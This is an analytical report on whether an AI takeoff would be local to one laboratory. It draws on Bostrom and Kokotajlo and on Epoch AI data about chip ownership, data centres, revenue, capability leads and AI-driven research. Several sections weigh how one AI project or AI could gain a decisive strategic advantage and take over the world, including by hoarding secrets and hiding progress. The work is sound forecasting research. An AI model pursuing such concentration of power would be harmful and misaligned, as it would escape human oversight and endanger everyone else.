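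| Value added | $80 billion | $120 trillion | 0.07% |

Halden already uses more computing power than the rest of the world combined, but its value added would have to double between ten and eleven times relative to everyone else's before it exceeded theirs. Both results are correct. Halden's 60% share of computing power gives it a good chance of building the best AI next year, but with only 0.07% of value added, it could not outbid even a medium-sized country for steel, land or electricity.

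Computing power is an input, so a rise in one firm's share of it may come well before a rise in its share of output. The rise in output may also never come, if the firm's models disappoint or the companies that rent it chips decide to keep them for their own use. Share of computing power is therefore more useful as an early warning of a local takeoff, and share of output is more useful for judging whether one has happened.

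### What world output leaves out

Christiano (2018) begins *Takeoff speeds* by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. He calls the breakthrough a "fast takeoff", which combines speed with locality in one label. However, his test of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling is only about speed, as is the further condition that AI Impacts quotes, an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

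If world output had been growing at its usual rate of about 3% a year beforehand, Christiano's test would count both worked cases in the table of growing shares as fast takeoffs. The test can't distinguish the world where the leader has 67% after a year from the one where it has 6%. This doesn't count against it as a measure of speed, but using the result as evidence about locality requires an assumption that the test doesn't check.

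World output is also a late sign that one part of the economy is pulling ahead. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and argues that the AI part may have no major effect on the total until it is almost large enough to transform it. If an AI sector with 0.1% of world output doubles every year, it adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to world growth in the first year, less than the normal variation from year to year. It would have to reach a few per cent of world output before anyone noticed it in the total.

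The way statisticians value goods can hide improvements as well. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. A $100 basket of goods now costs $55, so the same spending buys about 80% more. Making the cheaper half another thousand times cheaper would lower the cost of the basket only to just over $50, so the same spending would buy about twice as much as it did originally.

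Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that world output is only loosely connected to what matters in a takeoff. His main concern is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks this could easily come before growth speeds up. He lists several things he would rather know about the period leading up to it, including whether progress in AI capabilities is widely distributed or concentrated in a few projects. He expects these things to correlate with the result of Christiano's test, but probably not very strongly.

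A historical example from Kokotajlo shows that power can become far more concentrated while world output stays on its old trend. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output did not begin to grow much faster until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

The same could happen if an AI project keeps its technology to itself. Kokotajlo imagines a cold war in which most of the world's best AI research is not for sale, so it has little effect on world output. He also imagines a government that joins forces with a leading technology company, takes over all the major computing centres in the country and builds a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, far too much for ordinary businesses, so the economy changes only gradually. World output doubles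 over four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's definition this takeoff is slow, although a single project made the breakthrough.

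## Models of one project's lead over its rivals

A project can be first to make a breakthrough and still lose its lead. How far ahead it gets depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts and how soon its rivals can follow.

### Takeoffs shorter than the gap between projects

In *A Decisive Strategic Advantage?*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that if a takeoff lasts only hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects may go through it at the same time, and none may ever be far enough ahead to overpower the others. If it lasts months, either outcome is possible.

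To estimate the usual gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop.

| Technology | Approximate gap between leader and follower |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months |

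The follower often had help from spies or published information. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer match for AI, because they don't require new factories. Two of the most important ideas in public-key cryptography came out of universities in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers at Britain's communications security group had known them since the early 1970s. Bostrom expected gaps between projects to shrink but not to vanish. If two projects take different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch everything its rival does.

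Six cases is a small sample, and in all of them people did the research at ordinary human speed. Those cases may still be the right comparison if the leader keeps its AI to itself, because the second project then has only ordinary tools until its own takeoff begins. But if the leader sells its AI early on, it speeds up its rivals too. In her reading group on the book, Katja Grace pointed out that most of a project's early improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project at that stage.

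Two projects can also go through a takeoff at the same time and finish far apart. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the leader becomes superintelligent three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Any lead of more than three months would let the leader become superintelligent before the rival's crossover, and five of the six historical gaps were longer than that.

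The example works because progress speeds up near the end. Bostrom compared the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap between them widens once the first starts down the other side. Yudkowsky's equation for engineers who run on their own chips gives an extreme version, in which speed is inversely proportional to the time left before speed becomes infinite. Although a rival that starts six months behind never falls further behind than that, the leader is 1.5 times as fast as the rival when the leader has twelve months left and seven times as fast when it has one month left.

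### Thirty years of progress in four months

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) extended the argument to longer takeoffs. Kokotajlo assumed that Christiano was right to expect something "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with many projects advancing together. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would be able to take over the world.

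Kokotajlo's argument starts with war. He imagined rating countries at war as chess players are rated, with Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means winning about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. In a dogfight against planes thirty years older, he wrote, only ammunition would limit how many the newer planes could shoot down. He concluded that on several occasions in the last three centuries, one country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years before. This never happened because no country ever got thirty years ahead of the rest.

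Thirty years of progress would take three years if progress became ten times faster, and 0.3 years, or about four months, if it became a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo therefore thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

Hanson had argued that to get that far ahead, a single project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo thought hoarding made this unnecessary. In his model, each project can use all public innovations plus the ones it has kept to itself. Suppose 1,000 innovations are public, the leader has hoarded 100, and ten rivals have each hoarded a different 80. Together the rivals have discovered eight times as many secrets as the leader, but each can use only 1,080 innovations while the leader can use 1,100. Since the leader also discovers slightly more each year than any single rival, its stock of secrets keeps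 growing relative to each of theirs.

A project can hold its lead only if it can keep its secrets and fund itself. Kokotajlo thought leaks and successful spying would become only a little more common during the takeoff, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its industrial machines secret, but Kokotajlo thought an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project. He also noted that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing roughly a billion dollars a year for its parent company. A leading project might likewise survive for five years or so on money from investors, a parent company or a government.

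Kokotajlo imagined the leading AI firms "going quiet" early in the takeoff, when they stop publishing their research but still use public research. The leader starts a year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales cut this lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. By his own conversion, though, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches the thirty-year mark only if progress is at least sixty times faster. His scenario therefore needs a speed-up from the upper part of Christiano's range.

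Kokotajlo also considered whether the other projects could unite against the leader. He thought a coalition to share AI research would be harder to form than a trading bloc, because AI progress depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a coalition that did succeed would itself be a project that had pulled ahead. This second reply shifts from single firms to coalitions. A coalition of most of the world's AI firms could have a decisive advantage, but the takeoff would be much less local than if one firm had it.

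### An army without its supply chain

One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 would have been far weaker in 1910 because its army depended on fuel, steel and munitions that the earlier world could not supply in the necessary quantity or quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed and then use the industry there. The reader expected Europe to fall as fast as the tanks arrived, but thought the tanks would run out of petrol. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

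The same reader gave Afghanistan as a real example of a roughly thirty-year gap. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the United States suffered a political defeat. Neither of them was sure what to conclude about AI from this.

The objection seems relevant to a laboratory, which depends on outsiders even more than an army does. Another reader said the right comparison is a country with one company thirty years ahead of its time, where everyone else is no more advanced than the country's neighbours. Such a company might have plans for advanced machines but no supplier able to make the parts. A lead in AI research could still be decisive if the AI can do enough damage, or win enough influence, with existing equipment.

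Readers also doubted that a project could afford to keep its technology to itself for long. In a very fast-growing economy, a backer who is rich this year may be relatively poor next year, so projects that sell their technology could soon outspend those that don't. One reader suggested that a project could avoid this problem by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

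### Ideas ahead and years ahead

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he said no commenter had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose a leader and its rival each gain 100 ideas a year, and the leader has 300 more than the rival. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's present level. If both now gain 1,000 ideas a year, the rival needs less than four months to gain the same 300 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas.

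The leader may reach that point if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. He thought it more realistic that the leader would discover perhaps 10% of its new ideas itself and get 90% from public research. This is like a strong wind supplying 90% of the acceleration and pushing both cars equally. The first car's lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

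With the figures above, 900 of the leader's 1,000 new ideas a year would now be public. Even if the rival discovered nothing itself, it would gain those 900 a year, so the leader would need 2,700 more ideas than the rival to be three years ahead. The leader starts with 300 more and adds 100 a year to that gap, so reaching 2,700 would take 24 years, far longer than a takeoff lasting a few years. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

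A reader asked whether military advantage might depend on how many ideas ahead the leader is, rather than how many years. Kokotajlo replied that it might. But the difficulty remains even if lead is measured in ideas. At the old rate of 100 ideas a year, a thirty-year lead was 3,000 ideas, so a leader 300 ideas ahead has a tenth of the lead it needs, both before and after the speed-up.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* partly keeps the original conclusion. Kokotajlo still thought a single project's advantage could be decisive in a takeoff lasting several years, but he now saw a strong automatic force against it to the extent that many projects contributed to progress. He thought that doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough for a corporation to gain a decisive advantage. He didn't derive this figure, but it fits his analogy,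 in which a car that supplies more of its own acceleration gets less from the wind. Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a corporation could.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view it calls the dominance doctrine, which holds that once AI automates research, the ability of the best available AI will determine the pace of research. On this view, any gap between projects could only grow, and at an ever faster rate. This follows if each project can use only its own AI and its own discoveries, but not if rivals can rent the leader's AI or copy its results.

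### A race between growth and copying

A small model shows how much depends on copying. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. The leader's level *L* grows at a constant rate *g*. The follower does no research of its own, but copies the leader and so closes the gap at a rate λ:

d*L*/d*t* = *gL*

d*F*/d*t* = λ(*L* − *F*)

Here *F* is the follower's level. If λ is 1 a year and the leader stood still, the follower would close about 63% of the gap in a year. But the leader keeps moving. Writing *r* for *F*/*L*, we get

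d*r*/d*t* = λ − (*g* + λ)*r*,

so *r* rises when it is below λ/(*g* + λ) and falls when it is above. Wherever the follower starts, it eventually settles at that fraction of the leader's level. From then on both grow at the same rate, and the follower stays ln(1 + *g*/λ)/*g* years behind.

| Leader's growth rate, *g* (per year) | Copying rate, λ (per year) | Leader doubles every | Follower's level | Follower's lag |
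|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 17 months | 67% | 10 months |
| 5 | 1 | 1.7 months | 17% | 4 months |
| 5 | 10 | 1.7 months | 67% | 1 month |

If growth becomes ten times faster but copying doesn't, the follower drops from 67% to 17% of the leader's level, even though it is fewer months behind than before. If copying also becomes ten times faster, the follower stays at 67%. Locality therefore depends on whether research speeds up more than copying does.

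If the levels are levels of output, we can also add up the followers' output. Two followers at 67% of the leader's output together produce more than the leader. At 17% each, it takes six followers to match the leader, so a leader with only five would produce more than all of them combined.

Real followers also do research. If the follower's own work would make it grow at a rate *h*, where *h* is less than *g*, it settles at λ/(λ + *g* − *h*) of the leader's level. With *g* = 5, *h* = 4 and λ = 1, that is 50%, instead of the 17% it would reach by copying alone. If *h* equals *g*, even slow copying eventually closes the gap. A follower with as many chips and researchers as the leader might have an *h* close to *g*, unless the leader's research is faster because its AI is better.

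*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes that complication in a more detailed model. The follower does its own research and, until it overtakes the leader, also benefits from the spread of the leader's progress. Research productivity depends on capability in the same way for both, so a follower with less capable AI also gets less out of its research. In the small model, this would mean that falling behind lowers *h*.

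The copying rate λ is harder to predict than the growth rate *g*. Kokotajlo expected leaks to continue at human speed, which would hold λ roughly constant while *g* rose. But AI might also help people understand stolen code or reproduce published results, which would raise λ too. Bostrom thought copying could become harder as the gap widened, because a follower with primitive AI might be unable to use discoveries made for a more advanced kind. He also thought an AI might keep secrets better than a company does, because it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

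Theft can bypass much of this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a huge lead in capability is unlikely because, with today's cybersecurity, developers can't prevent well-resourced states from stealing a model's weights. A rival that steals the weights gets the leader's current model in one step, though it still needs the skill to use and improve it.

However, a single theft helps the thief less when the leader is growing fast. If *g* is 0.5 and the thief makes no further progress, it still has 88% of the leader's level after three months. If *g* is 5, it has 29%. The thief will do better if it uses the stolen AI for research, but then it needs enough computing power to run many copies.

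Followers can also catch up without copying anyone. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares successive models from the same developers and finds that developers improve more in the abilities where they lag. After accounting for a developer's previous model, the paper finds no evidence that a stronger rival predicts a stronger new model, which one would expect if developers were mainly copying the leader. The estimated effect of a one-point improvement in the best rival is −0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.12, so a modest positive effect remains possible. The paper suggests diminishing returns as one explanation, since fixing a weakness may be easier than extending a strength. If so, the gap between laboratories could narrow even if they kept all their methods secret, though leaderboards don't include unreleased models.

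### Which feedback loops fit inside a laboratory

In 2025, Forethought distinguished three feedback loops through which AI can drive further AI progress: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and helping produce more chips. The loops differ in speed and in how many other organisations have to take part.

| Loop | What improves | Who has to take part besides the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
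| Software | Algorithms and training methods | Nobody, if it has secure access to enough chips |
| Chip design | Computing power per chip | Chip manufacturers and the makers of their equipment |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Equipment makers, builders, miners and power companies |

A laboratory can run the software loop on the chips it already uses. It can use a better training method in its next experiment as soon as it finds one, without telling outsiders. Manufacturing a better chip takes months. The laboratory might keep the design for itself, but what the manufacturer learns in making it may improve the chips it makes for others. To expand production, people or robots have to build factories, which now takes years and involves firms in many countries. These firms usually have good reason to sell to more than one customer, so gains in chip technology and chip production spread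 more easily than gains in software.

A software-only takeoff is therefore the most likely to be local, provided the software loop can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining when better technology raises technology's growth rate, even if other inputs stay fixed. In its basic model, where research labour is fixed, this requires that a 1% increase in the stock of ideas raise the discovery of new ideas by more than 1%. Studies of past software and AI algorithms suggest that it doesn't, unless there are further feedback loops. AI that does research would add one, because better software would also increase research labour. This could happen inside a single laboratory, although the laboratory might soon run short of computing power for experiments.

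Before such a loop starts, the laboratory can be a very small part of the economy. In Grace's reading group, Christiano described how a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly have 90%, without gaining anything new, if other people discovered that its kind of research was worth far more than they had thought. He considered this unlikely because it requires a rapid change that almost nobody anticipates. Investors who did anticipate it would already have put more money into the company's rivals.

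*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a table of numbers to describe feedback within and between projects. The diagonal entries show the strength of each actor's own feedback loop, and the other entries show how much each actor contributes to another's future research. In the paper's closed-laboratory scenario, internal loops are strong and exchange is weak. In its global-competition scenario, actors put in more effort and improvements pass between blocs, though unequally and with a longer delay.

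The off-diagonal entries can determine whether progress accelerates or dies out. In a simplified example with two laboratories, each round of improvements in a laboratory leads to 0.8 times as many in its next round, so each laboratory's progress would die out on its own. If each round also produces 0.3 times as many improvements in the other laboratory, the total is 1.1, and both keep accelerating in a global takeoff.

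Suppose the first laboratory's own figure is 1.1, while the second's remains 0.8. Without any exchange, the first takes off and the second stalls. If the first also passes on 0.1 improvements for each of its own, the second settles at a third as many improvements as the leader and grows at the same rate. A small leak is therefore enough to turn a takeoff by one laboratory into a takeoff by both.

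### Why a leader might choose to hide its progress

The leader has some control over copying, because it decides what its rivals can see. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choices depend on one state's lead over the other, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do and uncertainty about the technology. The model takes the lead as given, so we can learn little from it about how a state gains one.

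*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a lead that arises from firms' own choices. Their research risks a disaster that would affect all of them, so they have a reason to agree on a slower pace. Each firm's newest capabilities remain hidden until it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the further a firm that secretly breaks the agreement can get before its rival responds, and the stronger the temptation to cheat.

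The copying model gives a rough estimate of how much a delay could matter. If the follower can copy only what the leader had *d* years ago, its long-run level relative to the leader's is multiplied by *e*^(−*gd*). With λ = 1 and *g* = 0.5, a delay of three months reduces the follower from 67% of the leader's level to 59%. With *g* = 5, the same delay reduces it from 17% to 5%. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm earns nothing from its new capabilities until it deploys them, so a leader that needs money for more chips can't hide its model indefinitely.

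## Measured shares of compute, revenue and capability among AI firms

According to the latest public estimates, no AI firm is close to having more computing power than the rest of the world combined, and each firm's revenue is still tiny compared with world output. But a handful of firms own most of the chips, and a handful of laboratories build the leading models. In a local takeoff, one firm's share would keep rising, but these firms could keep the same shares for decades, so this concentration doesn't by itself make a takeoff local. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, so a mistake in its methods could affect several of them.

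### Who owns the chips

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Microsoft had a little under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI compares chips by dividing each one's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software.

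These shares give a Herfindahl index of roughly 1,200 to 1,400 if no other owner is larger than Oracle. That is below the US Department of Justice's threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They went from owning 1.7 times as much as all other owners combined to owning 2.4 times as much, and this ratio grew by about 23% a year. But the five compete with one another, so their combined growth is weak evidence of whether any one of them is pulling ahead.

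The rise may also have slowed. Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI infers purchases from analysts' estimates, capital spending and what Nvidia tells investors about its customers. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud companies, which Epoch AI takes to mean four of the five, excluding Meta. In the quarter ending in January 2026, all five, including Meta, accounted for only slightly more than half, and Nvidia said that growth had come mainly from other customers.

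### Which laboratories use them

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power the five best-equipped laboratories were using at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the time.

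| Laboratory | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

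OpenAI's estimated computing power is only about 10% greater than Google DeepMind's, and the two intervals overlap so much that DeepMind may well have ranked first. DeepMind's interval is wide because Google doesn't disclose how much of its computing power goes to DeepMind.

The Herfindahl index among the five laboratories is about 2,220, slightly above the 2,000 that five equal shares would give. It would rise to only about 2,450 if DeepMind were at the top of its interval and the others were at their central estimates.

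Together the five used between 38% and 51% of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, people running freely available models, and firms working on image generation, biology or robotics. Meta and Google also use a great deal to choose which posts and adverts people see. The Herfindahl index is much lower if we include all these users. It would be at most about 1,300 even if each were as large as OpenAI.

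OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, so its research used perhaps 5% to 7% of the world's supply. The estimates leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total share by about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Whether the laboratories' share keeps rising

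OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. It roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third that year. Anthropic's computing power was probably growing even faster.

Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with a scenario in which the top two laboratories start with 20% of the world's computing power. They quadruple their computing power every year, while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This growth can't continue through the sixth year, because the two would need more chips than exist.

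The illustration also requires everyone else to slow down. When the two leaders have 20% and the world total triples, everyone else's computing power grows 2.75-fold. If the others kept growing at that rate, the leaders would have about 62% after five years instead of 80%, and chip production would have to grow faster and faster to supply them all. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI estimates that once the leaders can no longer grow by taking a larger share, continued quadrupling would require spending to more than double every year. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

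A rising share of the world's chips could therefore be an early sign of a local takeoff, but it could equally mean that two successful firms are outbidding less profitable users. For example, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. Deals like this let a laboratory with enough customers grow very quickly, although it then depends on a competitor for some of its most important equipment.

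### The largest data centres

A laboratory with a modest total share of compute might still gain an advantage from one huge data centre, because a large single site makes it easier to train a more capable model. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the electrical power available to their computers. As of November 2026, the largest it tracks is Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 follows with about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with about 824. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true order could differ. The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

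The record for computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. In Epoch AI's data, five companies held the record between August 2024 and May 2026: Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Amazon and Meta overtook each other three times in the first five months of 2026.

Colossus 2 may hold the record for longer. Epoch AI projected that it would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 and that no site would be much larger until the second half of 2027. That capacity would still be only about 5% of the AI computing power that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. SpaceXAI also shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, so the data centre may help several firms.

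### Revenue beside world output

Firms and newspapers usually give AI revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Epoch AI states as fact that Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but describes the figure of nearly $45 billion by May only as reported.

Recent revenue figures for OpenAI were harder to find in May, but its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. According to media reports, it spent $16 billion in 2025.

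World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a revenue run rate of $45 billion is less than 0.04% of it. A run rate of $100 billion would be less than 0.1%, and a firm would need $1.2 trillion in annual revenue to reach 1%. The firms' shares of value added would be smaller.

Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, which Epoch AI calls the fastest growth in history for a company of its size. Three more years at that rate would raise an annual run rate of $30 billion to $30 trillion, a quarter of today's world output. Growth in early 2026 was even faster, at a rate of about eightyfold a year, though Epoch AI thinks this is almost certainly unsustainable. Customers could not pay close to $30 trillion unless AI had already made the economy much larger. Still, if a firm's revenue keeps growing several times faster than everyone else's, its small share today is weak evidence that its share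 will stay small.

Revenue is a good measure of what customers will pay for the AI a laboratory sells, but it doesn't reflect AI the laboratory keeps for its own research until that AI leads to something the laboratory can sell.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each AI model. A single benchmark can distinguish between models for only a few years, because almost every model fails it at first and almost every good model later gets close to full marks.

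The index is based on a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. If *p* is the fraction of a benchmark that a model gets right, then approximately

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a*(*C* − *D*).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models get better. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were run on. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a capability score.

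Epoch AI then sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model with 160 is not twice as capable as one with 80. These differences are easiest to understand as years of progress. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

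Some of the data come from developers, who may publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. The index will still overestimate a model's capability if the developer tuned it to do well on particular benchmarks.

### Who has held the lead

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader changed 17 times from February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

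These figures count every change in the leading model, which makes firms' leads look less stable than they were. In eight of the 17 changes up to June 2026, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. The lead passed from one firm to another only nine times, based on the release dates in Epoch AI's data.

| Firm with the highest score | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2024 | April 2024 | 40 |
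| OpenAI | April 2024 | June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | At least early August 2026 | – |

OpenAI had the highest-scoring model about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. A reader would probably not guess this from the seven-week figure alone.

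OpenAI's lead did not keep growing. When it released o1 in December 2024, the model scored 7.5 points above the best model from any other firm, or about half a year of progress at the later pace. Five weeks later, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a model three points behind. By late February Anthropic was within one point, and in March Google took the lead. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was almost six points ahead of any rival's model, but Anthropic overtook it within seven weeks.

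Anthropic's lead after that was too small to be certain. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, and each score has a 90% interval of about three points either way.

Other large laboratories were further behind. At the start of August 2026, the best released models from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all scored about 154, a score first exceeded in December 2025. Google DeepMind had used about a third more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic's best model now scored eight points higher. Two Chinese firms, Moonshot and Alibaba, also scored higher than Google. A laboratory's share of computing power is therefore a rather poor guide to how good its next model will be, at least while several laboratories have enough to compete.

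### Leads that the index can miss

The index dates each lead from a model's release, but a laboratory may have been using the model for months by then. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. OpenAI may already have had the better model during the sixteen days when Google led the index in spring 2025.

A leader may also be further ahead in one field than its overall score suggests. The index gives each model a single capability score, so if a model does far better on one kind of task than its other results predict, much of the difference counts as error. A laboratory could have by far the best AI for AI research and still score about the same as its rivals.

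Cybersecurity may be an example of both problems. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and selected partners were using it before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found them, but it suggests that Anthropic had an unusually large lead in this field, even though OpenAI was ahead on the index throughout April and May.

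Large enough secret progress should eventually become visible. A laboratory whose private AI made its researchers several times more productive would probably release models that beat its rivals' by a growing margin, unless it held back its best work. Rivals needed about a year to catch up with GPT-4, but between 2024 and August 2026 they closed every large gap on the index within a few months.

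## Evidence on whether AI-assisted research gains stay inside a laboratory

AI-assisted research can lead to a local takeoff only if a laboratory keeps enough of the gains to outpace its rivals. Anthropic has told investors that it does, in a filing for its planned share sale quoted in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In the filing, the company describes how each version of its AI, Claude, helps to build the next. It believes that the computing power it uses to run Claude internally compounds these gains, "further strengthening our leadership position".

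There is now fairly good evidence that AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The evidence that this has widened the company's lead is much weaker, and a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to claim that its lead has grown.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

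Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The index also measures share of work rather than gain in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller if the tasks Claude leads weren't holding projects up, or larger if Claude also speeds up the tasks it shares with people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review of that code became the bottleneck.

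In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, partly by using an AI to judge whether agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) had succeeded. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

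| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' hours passed human hours | March 2026 | June 2026 or soon after |
| Agents' hours per human hour, August 2026 | 6, counting only interactive agents and the people directing them | 3.1, counting the whole research organisation |
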